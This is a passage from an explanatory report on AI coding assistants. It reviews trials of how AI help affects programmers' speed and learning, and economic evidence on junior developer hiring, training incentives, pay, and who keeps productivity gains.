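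Sample size is the most demanding requirement for comparing gains across skill levels. In a trial with n people, half of them with the tool, the standard error of the average gain is 2σ/√n, where σ is the spread of results between people. If half the participants are juniors and half seniors, the standard error of the difference between their gains is 4σ/√n, twice as large. If a trial needs 100 people to detect an average gain, it therefore needs 400 to detect an equally large difference between juniors' and seniors' gains, and 1,600 to detect a difference half that size. Google's trial had 96 people, and METR's had 16 and then 57, although METR gained precision by having each developer do many tasks.

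A large software company could find 1,600 developers, but it would have to persuade half of them to stop using AI tools. By early 2026, only 36 developers in the researchers' sample from the company with the doubling target still worked without AI.

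## What assistance does to learning

The measures in the previous section treat a developer's knowledge as fixed, but developers usually learn a new codebase or language as they work in it. If assistants help most where knowledge is partial, many of the people who gain most are still learning, and the tool may either help them learn the rest or keep them from learning it.

In the invented example, the veteran needs 150 minutes to add the late-payment fee unaided and 35 with the strong assistant. Suppose a year of doing such tasks by hand would cut the unaided time to 70 minutes and the assisted time to 25, while a year of handing them to an agent would change neither. The assistant would then save 45 minutes for a veteran who had learned the system and 115 for one who hadn't. So a gain that stays large year after year may mean that the user isn't learning. This does little harm until the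 assistant makes a mistake that only someone who knows the system would notice.

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best test so far of how AI assistance affects a programmer's learning. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once, such as starting one download while waiting for another. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as "mostly junior", although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. All of them used Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio. About three quarters had used asyncio, a better-known library for the same purpose, so they already had some of the knowledge the exercises required.

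Participants had up to 35 minutes for two exercises: a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a routine that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone got starter code, a short explanation of the concepts and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and explaining concepts. They knew the quiz was coming but were told to work as fast as they could.

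Shen and Tamkin write that the AI group scored 17% lower, and others have repeated that figure. The difference is in percentage points, and it may be slightly smaller than 17. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, though its chart puts the second figure nearer 65%. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The reported effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points, so the trial is good evidence that assistance reduced learning but weak evidence about how much.

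The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the exercises, and the median participant with AI ran into one. Many of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding Trio concepts that the quiz also covered. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to diagnose faults by running into errors and resolving them. That is plausible, but the breakdown by question type was exploratory, and the trial did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

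They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
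| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took no longer. This is encouraging, but participants chose how to use the tool, and those who already partly understood the subject would be more likely both to ask good conceptual questions and to do well on the quiz. An average of 86% from two people is very weak evidence. The people who asked for repeated fixes were the slowest and scored lowest, perhaps because they were struggling from the start. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites the trial as showing that full delegation harmed learning most, but these averages don't support that.

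People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, so slowing people down may not be enough to make them learn.

### Why the work went no faster

Participants with AI took about 23 minutes on average and those without it about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39). This result fits poorly with the claim that people with partial knowledge gain the most, because these participants had partial knowledge.

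One reason is that the trial was too small to measure speed well. A two-minute difference with that p-value is compatible with AI saving as much as seven minutes, more than a quarter of the time, or adding about three. The 35-minute limit also lowered the average time of the group without AI, because four of its 26 members ran out of time before finishing the second exercise, while everyone with AI finished it.

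An earlier pilot by Shen and Tamkin suggests another reason. It gave 20 people the same two exercises. Those with AI were clearly faster, and 90% of them finished both exercises, compared with 60% of those without. The recordings showed people without AI stuck on ordinary Python syntax, such as how to format text or catch an error. Shen and Tamkin wanted to measure the learning of Trio, so they added hints about that syntax to the main trial, and the clear advantage in speed disappeared. In the time model, the hints, starter code and short tutorial all reduce F, the time spent finding out what to do, which is where an assistant saves the most time for someone with partial knowledge. A developer learning a new library at work seldom has a tutorial that covers exactly what she needs. The pilot was small, though, so its speed-up may have been partly luck.

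Using the assistant also took up much of the time it saved. Some people spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions. Those who pasted the answers in directly finished fastest, while those who copied them by hand took about as long as people without AI. An agent from late 2026 could do both exercises from one instruction, so it would save much more time. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be larger too, because writing a question makes people think about the problem.

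Anthropic expects AI to save more time on repetitive or familiar tasks, contrary to the view that unfamiliar work gains most. It suggests that AI may speed up skills people already have while making it harder to develop new ones. Its evidence for large savings is its own earlier estimate, based on conversations with Claude rather than a trial, that AI can cut the time for some tasks by 80%. METR's developers, by contrast, lost more time to AI on the kinds of task they knew well. Both findings could hold if part of the time on an unfamiliar task goes into understanding it. A user can finish sooner by handing that part to the AI, or learn by doing it themselves. The group that had the assistant write everything was the fastest and among the least informed.

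### Students who remembered less

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, studied people with much less knowledge. They gave 59 computer science students at the University of New South Wales, most with a year or less of C programming, 30 minutes for three introductory exercises. One group could use ChatGPT-4.5 and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. The researchers analysed 55 students' results.

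Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the exercises and the others 69%. Both groups then answered ten questions about the work without access to their code, and the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the difference arose during the exercises. Students with ChatGPT said on average that 45% of the code they submitted was their own, and the others said 81%.

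The quiz covered both general programming concepts and details of the submitted solutions. One question required students to recall a line of their own code. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those without ChatGPT could do so accurately, compared with 48% of those with it. Students who pasted in an answer had little reason to remember a line of it. Part of the gap therefore reflects memory of one small program, which matters less than being able to write or check the next one.

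The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the exercises, 16 minutes against 24, and three of its members finished the hardest exercise in under a minute. Bergh and colleagues reasonably decided not to adjust for this, because the tool caused the difference and they wanted to know its total effect. But that leaves open whether the students learned less per minute or only had less time. If they only had less time, a student who spent the other eight minutes studying the solution might have caught up. Half the group used ChatGPT only to check or debug code they had written themselves, and the researchers did not plan to compare them with the students who pasted in its code.

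Over whole courses, AI assistance shows no clear average loss or gain in learning. The meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues discussed above also combined ten studies of learning, with 1,069 students from middle school to university. Each compared exam results after a period of teaching with or without AI. The pooled effect was 0.14 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.47.

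That average mixes two kinds of exam. In three of the studies, the students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, and their advantage was 0.76. In the other seven, nobody could use AI in the exam, and the effect was −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24). The exam rules accounted for about 45% of the variation between studies, while the length of the course, the programming language and the students' level explained none of it. Only the −0.06 is evidence about learning, because an exam with ChatGPT open measures what the student and ChatGPT can do together.

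An effect near zero is still much better than the large loss in the Trio trial. The courses lasted weeks or months, so students who skipped the thinking in one exercise could make up for it in a lecture or before the exam. Teachers had also often designed the lessons around the tool. However, six of the ten studies did not assign students at random, and the interval includes both a moderate loss and a small gain. Maier and colleagues found no study of what happens to working developers' skills.

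### Does checking take unaided practice?

The argument that partial knowledge brings the largest gain assumes that people can recognise a wrong answer before they can produce a right one. But they may acquire this ability mainly by producing answers, getting them wrong and finding out why. Before coding agents, a developer would search for an answer, read the explanations, weigh the alternatives and write a fix she could justify. *Agents That Teach* treats this as unplanned learning and argues that an agent removes it along with the work. A graduate who hands everything to an agent might then never learn enough to catch its mistakes. Maier and colleagues call it a paradox that AI makes critical evaluation and code reasoning more important in professional work, while students who rely on it may lose those skills.

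Developers share the worry. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of surveyed practitioners named skill degradation as a problem, and the same share named reduced understanding of generated code. The paper acknowledges that these answers don't measure ability. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), Latif, Raihan and Ahsan surveyed 116 Bangladeshi developers and observed 14 at work, and found that they sometimes accepted code they could not fully verify or explain. People can also mistake what they do with the tool for what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who solved logic puzzles with AI help did worse when they had to work unaided, much as the BCG consultants could no longer do data science without ChatGPT.

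An assistant can also teach, since it will explain a line of code at any hour, as often as the user asks. The best evidence for this comes from outside programming. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the laboratory groups, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students in these groups scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

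Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, so finishing early could not have reduced what the students with AI learned, as it may have for the New South Wales students. The AI group spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating explains about a fifth of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

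Most ChatGPT users had it explain things. About 9% had it do the work for them, and their essays were much better than the control group's on the day but no better a week later. That is only six or seven people, and they chose to work that way, so Contractor and Reyes also collected six experiments that randomly chose which learners to steer towards a particular way of using the same tool, such as a tutor that gives hints instead of answers. Four of the six raised later test scores, mostly by 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations. These experiments are much stronger evidence than the table of Trio users that how people use AI affects learning. In one of the two exceptions, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam results.

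The evidence that explanations help learners is thinner for code. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested AI-written walk-throughs of how a program runs. They improved novices' immediate results at Delft, mostly in the lesson on one kind of loop, and made no overall difference at Toronto. One student in New South Wales asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give only hints. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second exercise.

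AI tools may help people learn more by giving them access to new areas than by explaining things. The Trio trial compared people who learned the library with AI to people who learned it without AI, but outside a trial, many developers would never have opened Trio. The developers who began using several new languages after adopting Claude Code might have learned only half as much about each as they would have by hand, and would still know more than if they had not tried. A developer learns nothing about Rust, though, from a program that an agent wrote and the developer never read. Nobody has yet tested how much these developers learned.

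Both sides can be right, since explanations help people who ask for them and delegation saves effort for people who don't, so the disagreement is about what people do when nobody steers them. In New South Wales, 15 of the 29 students with ChatGPT pasted in the question and accepted the answer. In the Trio trial, where the instructions stressed speed, 12 of the 24 people in the table relied on the assistant for most of the code or the debugging. Contractor and Reyes's students, who could win prizes for doing well on the tests, mostly asked for explanations. A developer with a deadline is more like the people in the first two studies, and an agent makes delegation easier than a chatbot does.

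Prior knowledge also seems to affect who learns from AI assistance. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers drafted with AI and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than seniors who had not. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, but more of them did either well or badly, as if some had learned from the tool and others had used it in place of practice. If programming works the same way, assistance would fill gaps in the knowledge of people who already know a good deal, and the outcome for beginners would depend on how they use it.

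People can practise checking code directly, so unaided practice is probably not the only way to learn to check it. Adrian Harwood, who heads research software engineering at the University of Manchester, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, that his juniors never run a project alone. Senior engineers review their code, including the AI-written parts, and teach them "how to police the tool". No trial has compared this training with writing code by hand. The training also takes up the seniors' reviewing time, which the assistants have already made scarce.

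### From one session to a career

Shen and Tamkin tested people straight after exercises that lasted at most 35 minutes, Bergh and colleagues tested again after two days, and Contractor and Reyes after a week. Seven of the ten studies in the meta-analysis lasted less than ten weeks. Studies this short could overstate or understate the effect of assistance over a career of decades. Forgetting the details of Trio may not matter, because a developer can look them up again, and the library may be obsolete in five years. But if she learns a little less from each of several hundred problems, the loss may show up only when she has to diagnose a failure that the agent can't explain.

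The longest record comes from competitive programming, where Yao followed 10,419 users of the contest website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among most users, stronger signs were associated with slower rating growth, by about 6% of the average gain. Among those who had reached international contests that ban AI, he found no significant link. For recent entrants to one of those contests, a larger increase in these signs was associated with higher team scores (p = 0.055).

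Yao's explanation is that contests without AI admit the people who used it to practise and exclude those who used it to avoid practising. But someone who practises only on easy problems would leave a similar trace and also improve slowly. The difference between the two groups was near zero among people who joined before the AI tools were available and grew with each later group of entrants, which is some evidence against that alternative. Still, small rating differences are weak evidence of how well someone would maintain an invoicing system.

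Evidence from other professions mostly concerns people losing skills they already had. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study had no random assignment, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Research on pilots has found that automation leaves their manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Those abilities are closer to what a developer needs when supervising an agent. For software, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds only industry data and developers' own reports.

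None of these studies covers developers who never had the skill. Today's senior developers learned to program before coding agents arrived, so their success in supervising agents doesn't show that the next generation will be able to do the same. The first people to work with coding agents from their first day in a job started in about 2025, so no one will be able to see what kind of senior developers they become for several years.

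A firm could find out sooner by having juniors on randomly chosen teams do part of their work without AI, then testing every junior once a year on bugs planted in unfamiliar code. Those teams would work more slowly for several years, and some of the juniors would leave for other employers before the firm benefited from their training.

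## Junior hiring, pay and who keeps the gains

Juniors can learn on the job only if a firm hires them. Several trials found larger productivity gains for junior developers than for senior ones, but these gains don't necessarily lead firms to hire more juniors or pay them better. A firm that gets 50% more work out of each junior can either take on more work or employ fewer juniors. Pay depends on how easily the firm could replace a person as well as on how much that person produces.

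### More output per hour, fewer hours

Suppose an assistant raises output per hour by a factor A, so each piece of work takes 1/A of the time it used to. If labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to cut prices in step, the price also falls to 1/A of its old level. How much more customers then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. When the price falls by 1%, they buy about e% more. The quantity sold rises by a factor A^e, and each unit takes 1/A of the time, so hours worked change by the factor

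A^e × 1/A = A^(e − 1).

With A = 1.5, hours fall by 18% if e is 0.5, stay the same if e is 1, and rise by 22% if e is 1.5.

For the invoicing company's existing product, e may be low, because a client that already has invoicing software won't buy a second copy when the price drops. It may be much higher for small custom programs like the accountant's fee calculator, which few businesses would have paid a developer to write. A single firm can face a higher e than its industry, since it can win customers from rivals. An early adopter may therefore hire more developers while the industry employs fewer.

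This arithmetic treats all developers alike. How the hours divide between juniors and seniors also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, model a firm in which juniors handle the simpler tasks and seniors the more complex ones. AI takes over the simplest tasks completely, makes juniors more productive at the tasks they keep, and lets them take on some work that seniors used to do. On a task that juniors keep, their hours change by the factor

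ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1).

δ is the juniors' productivity gain on that task, and σ measures how easily the firm can replace one kind of task with another. The factor ρ is at most 1, and it falls as AI makes other tasks cheaper and the firm relies on those instead.

Suppose the invoicing company's juniors together work 1,000 hours a month, and an agent takes over tasks that used to fill 200 of those hours. On the other 800 hours, it makes juniors 50% more productive, and σ is 0.5. Even with ρ at 1, the 800 hours fall to 800 × 1.5^(−0.5) = 653. The company would need as many junior hours as before only if it moved 347 hours of other work to its juniors or sold a good deal more software. A trial that gives everybody the same task measures only δ, so it can show a large gain for juniors even at a firm that is about to hire fewer of them.

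### The expert and inexpert parts of a job

Pay depends partly on how many people can do the work that remains after automation. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks in the United States, two jobs in which computers took over many routine tasks. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' real hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

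Autor and Thompson's explanation is that software removed different parts of the two jobs. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which fewer people could do. Inventory clerks no longer did the tracking and price calculations that had required training, so they were left with counting and stocking, which almost anyone could do. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give general predictions for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks to automation.

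| | Expert tasks automated | Inexpert tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Up | Up |
| Average expertise of the remaining work | Down | Up |
| Employment | Up | Flat or down |
| Wages | Flat or down | Up |

To test this across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson estimated how much expertise each task needs from how rare and specialised the words in its description are. Wages rose by 18% where an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, according to *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), their essay applying the idea to AI. Employment tended to fall in those occupations.

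The essay includes programming among its examples. Basic coding may be an inexpert task for a senior engineer and an expert one for a junior developer, so automating it can help one and harm the other. The effect on juniors depends on whether junior and senior developers have separate jobs. If they do, AI removes the expert part of the junior job, so more people can do it, and junior employment rises while pay falls. If they do the same job, AI removes its inexpert part, so fewer people qualify, and those excluded are mostly juniors. US data on young workers show fewer hires and steady pay, which fits the second case better. But people like the accountant, who now write small programs without being employed as developers, would not appear in those data as new junior programmers.

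The clerks' history doesn't settle how the mechanism works. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that e is above 1, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because higher productivity had satisfied the demand for their work. This is what happens in the arithmetic above when e is low.

### Who pays for training

A graduate costs the invoicing company money at first, because he produces little and takes up other people's time. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for skills that a worker can take to a rival. Employers get round this by having juniors do useful work while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. Junior programmers similarly learn by fixing small bugs and writing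 routine tests, but agents now do much of that work.

This problem is worse for general skills than for knowledge of a company's own code. Familiarity with the invoicing code is worth little to another employer, so the company can pay for it with little fear of losing the investment. But a graduate who leaves can use his general experience and knowledge of Python elsewhere. A company that cuts training would therefore have most reason to cut the kind that helps people check an agent's work in any codebase.

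*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain. An apprentice can't afford the training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so he works in exchange for it. AI lowers the profit from training by doing the simple work, but it may also raise that profit by making a trained person more productive. Rayo called this "a race between the two" in an interview with Kellogg Insight (2026).

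AI's effect on apprenticeships depends on the value of a trained person working with AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. If this ratio is above about 2.72 (Euler's number), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as before AI. If it is lower, the employer has less knowledge left to sell to the apprentice and training gets shorter. Further advances in AI could then end apprenticeships altogether.

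For example, suppose an agent alone produces €100 of work a day and a trained developer using it produces €400. The ratio is 4, so training is attractive. If a better agent produces €200 alone and €500 with the developer, the ratio falls to 2.5. Training could then become less attractive, even though the developer produces €100 more a day with the better agent.

The ratio is hard to measure for programmers, and employers have other ways to recover the cost, such as paying juniors less while they learn. If assistants make juniors productive sooner, as Beck argues, the learning period also costs less. But the time seniors spend reviewing juniors' AI-written code adds to the cost.

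### When every applicant's code looks good

Employers also have to find out which juniors are good. Suppose half the applicants for a job are strong programmers, and a coding test passes 90% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones. An applicant who passes then has a 75% chance of being strong. If an AI assistant raises the pass rates to 95% and 80%, that chance falls to 54%, compared with 50% for an applicant picked at random. The employer may then rely more on past jobs and recommendations, which juniors have fewer of. Strong juniors lose most, because their test results barely distinguish them from weaker applicants.

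In *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, Ye (2025) looked for this effect among developers who contributed to the public projects of US listed companies. The data cover 26,026 GitHub accounts over the 18 months before and after Copilot's general release in June 2022. Ye compared the quarter of developers whose programming languages were most suited to AI with everyone else. Developers in that quarter became 1.16 percentage points more likely to contribute code to company projects in a given month, and the rise came mainly from senior developers.

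Juniors did not do more of this work, but they produced new projects that attracted more interest on GitHub. Seniors coded more in languages both familiar and new to them, while juniors coded more only in new ones, where nobody had a track record. Juniors who created new projects also became more likely to be promoted or move to another firm. Ye's explanation is that routine coding had become a poor way for juniors to prove themselves, so they put their effort into work that would still count.

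Ye infers this motive from what developers did, without data on how employers judged them. The juniors' shift to new languages also fits the claim that AI helps most with unfamiliar work. Ye measures seniority by GitHub account age, which averaged more than seven years, so some developers classed as junior may have been fairly experienced. Use of the languages best suited to AI, such as Python, may also have grown for other reasons during those three years.

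Some employers seem to worry about the problem. Ye reports that Amazon banned AI tools in job interviews because they hide what candidates can do. Ye also reports that HackerRank blamed a fall in early-career hiring on uncertainty about applicants' unaided ability, though HackerRank sells coding tests and so has an interest in that explanation.

### Junior jobs at firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger tested their model on résumés from LinkedIn. In a version revised in May 2026, they followed about 65 million workers at 281,000 US firms from 2015 to March 2025. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 10,433 firms met this test, but they accounted for about 16% of the jobs.

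Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others, while senior employment at adopters kept rising on its earlier trend. The fall in junior employment came from slower hiring rather than layoffs, since fewer juniors left adopting firms than before.

Hosseini and Lichtinger overstate the fall in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI when they put it at about 80%. These firms hired four fewer juniors a quarter, and the 80% comes from comparing that with an average of five across all firms, most of which are much smaller. The adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so their junior hiring fell by closer to 25%.

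They also used a language model to list the tasks in 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, tasks that AI can help with became less common in adopters' junior advertisements but not in their senior ones. The estimate for juniors falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They found no sign that tasks typical of senior jobs had moved into junior ones, which is the only effect that creates work for juniors in their model.

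Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when the tools were still chatbots and autocomplete. This timing weakens the case that AI replaced junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work eventually, and that hiring less now is cheaper than laying people off later. If firms expected too much too soon, some of the fall may be temporary.

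Another possibility is that something else happened to these firms at the same time. A separate analysis measures time for each firm from its first advertisement for an AI specialist. Junior employment showed no significant difference in the eight quarters before that date, started to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This makes a single economy-wide shock a less likely explanation. But a firm that starts looking for AI specialists may also be changing its strategy in other ways that affect juniors.

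### Young workers in exposed occupations

More recent evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, updated in August), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

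Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025, and experienced workers show nothing comparable. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample, so AI has not caused a general collapse in exposed jobs.

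Hiring accounts for the gap, as it does at the adopting firms. Young workers in exposed jobs left their employers less often than before, but firms hired fewer new ones.

Changes in employment also seem to depend on how people use AI in an occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude, which separates handing a task to the model from working on it together. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where people mainly worked with the model. Young workers also did worse in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, and experienced workers did better where knowledge comes from practice.

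This fits the idea that an assistant supplies what people have written down, but not things like the reason for the old rounding rule. However, the pattern for textbook knowledge is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for how many people in each occupation have degrees. They describe all their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the patterns.

### Software jobs, interest rates and over-hiring

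The 19% covers many occupations besides programming, including customer service and office work, so it is not an estimate of how many junior developer jobs have disappeared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded all computer occupations, their main regression estimate for the youngest workers hardly changed. It was only slightly smaller when they excluded technology firms, so a slump in technology hiring can't explain the overall gap.

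Three things other than AI could each have reduced junior developer hiring. A US tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately, which made developers more expensive to employ. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates started to rise in March 2022. Crane and Soto, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, tried to separate some of these causes. They found that employment growth among US programmers of all ages has been about 3 percentage points lower since ChatGPT's release, after allowing for what happened to the industries they work in.

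Across occupations, interest rates look like a weak explanation. Occupations exposed to AI are generally less sensitive to interest rates than others such as construction, and adjusting for this sensitivity left the estimate for young workers at about 18 points. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may be a poor guide to office work. A stronger argument against interest rates is that the gap has kept widening long after they peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that adopters' junior employment had not reacted more strongly than other firms' to surprise rate changes between 2015 and 2021, though that period ended before the much larger increases of 2022 and 2023.

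Over-hiring explains only part of the fall. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, and has since dropped by about 30 points. The boom was over by November 2022. If the drop were only a correction, it should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level, but relative employment is now about 17 points below that.

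Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate from 18 points to 9. If the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, the smaller estimate is better. But AI is particularly good at what people learn in formal education, so the adjustment may also remove part of its real effect. Remote work is another possible explanation, since it makes juniors harder to train. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis on the payroll data, the link remained.

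The payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, not clearly different from zero, in a large national survey. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration. The two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points, in professional, information and financial services, the group that includes most software companies. ADP's clients tend to be large, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to smaller firms outside the sample.

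Results from other countries are weaker. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Swedish study by Lodefalk and others (2026) that compared occupations within the same employers. It found that since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of workers over 50 has risen slightly. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that economic effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%, though their review dates from September 2025.

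Some of the harm to junior workers in the United States may come from a general hiring slowdown. In the payroll data, hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of AI exposure. When all firms hire less, people who need a first job are hurt before people who already have one. A slowdown could also explain some of the US gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI, because people often enter exposed jobs after college, at the ages the payroll study covers. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among occupations that don't require a degree.

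AI probably caused some of the fall in junior hiring in the United States, but how much is uncertain. The evidence is stronger for office jobs exposed to AI as a group than for programming alone, because several other shocks hit programming at almost the same time.

### Worker, firm or customer

Suppose a new feature for the invoicing software used to take 30 hours and cost €1,500, at €50 an hour. With an AI assistant it takes 20 hours and costs €1,000. The €500 saved can go to the customer as a lower price, to the firm as profit, or to the developers as higher pay. Who gets the saving also affects how much work there is, because customers buy more only if the price falls.

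| Who keeps the €500 | Price | Pay per hour | Change in hours, e = 0.5 | Change in hours, e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | €1,000 | €50 | −18% | +22% |
| Firm | €1,500 | €50 | −33% | −33% |
| Developers | €1,500 | €75 | −33% | −33% |

If the firm charges about €1,225 and keeps the rest of the saving, hours fall by 10% even when e is 1.5. Hours therefore grow only if customers respond strongly to lower prices and receive most of the saving. If developers kept the whole gain as pay, other developers would lose their jobs.

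Little of the gain had reached basic salaries by the middle of 2026. In the payroll data, young people's starting pay was not clearly related to how exposed their jobs were to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real basic pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. These figures leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's pay. Salaries also adjust slowly, so employment may have changed first.

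Investors expected some firms to keep part of the gain. Ye found that after Copilot's launch, share prices rose more at firms that were exposed to AI, did little innovation and had many senior developers. These price changes reflect what investors expected in 2022, and profits may have turned out differently.

Customers may not have gained much yet either, if most of the extra code has not become extra software. In Chen and Stratton's data, firms that adopted agents completed at most 12% more items of work, and Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose far less than commits.

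When the gains do arrive, the workers whose productivity rises most may not get the largest raises. The graduate at the invoicing company is more productive because the assistant supplies knowledge he lacks, but it would do the same for any other graduate. Copilot cost individuals $10 a month at launch. His employer could replace him with someone else who has a subscription, so it has little reason to share the gain with him.

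The developer who has maintained the system for five years is harder to replace, because an AI subscription doesn't include the history of the rounding rule. That knowledge gives her some bargaining power with her current employer but is worth little to another. The veteran's general experience is useful anywhere, and a rival firm with its own agents would pay for it. The veteran may therefore be in the best position to turn a productivity gain into higher pay, which fits Ide and Talamàs's prediction that autonomous AI raises the incomes of the most knowledgeable.

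Some developers keep part of the gain as easier work, without a pay rise. A developer who finishes a day's tasks by lunchtime can work more slowly in the afternoon, and some of METR's participants said that working with AI took less effort even when it took longer. The easier work lasts until the employer raises its targets, as the software company with the doubling goal did in June 2025.
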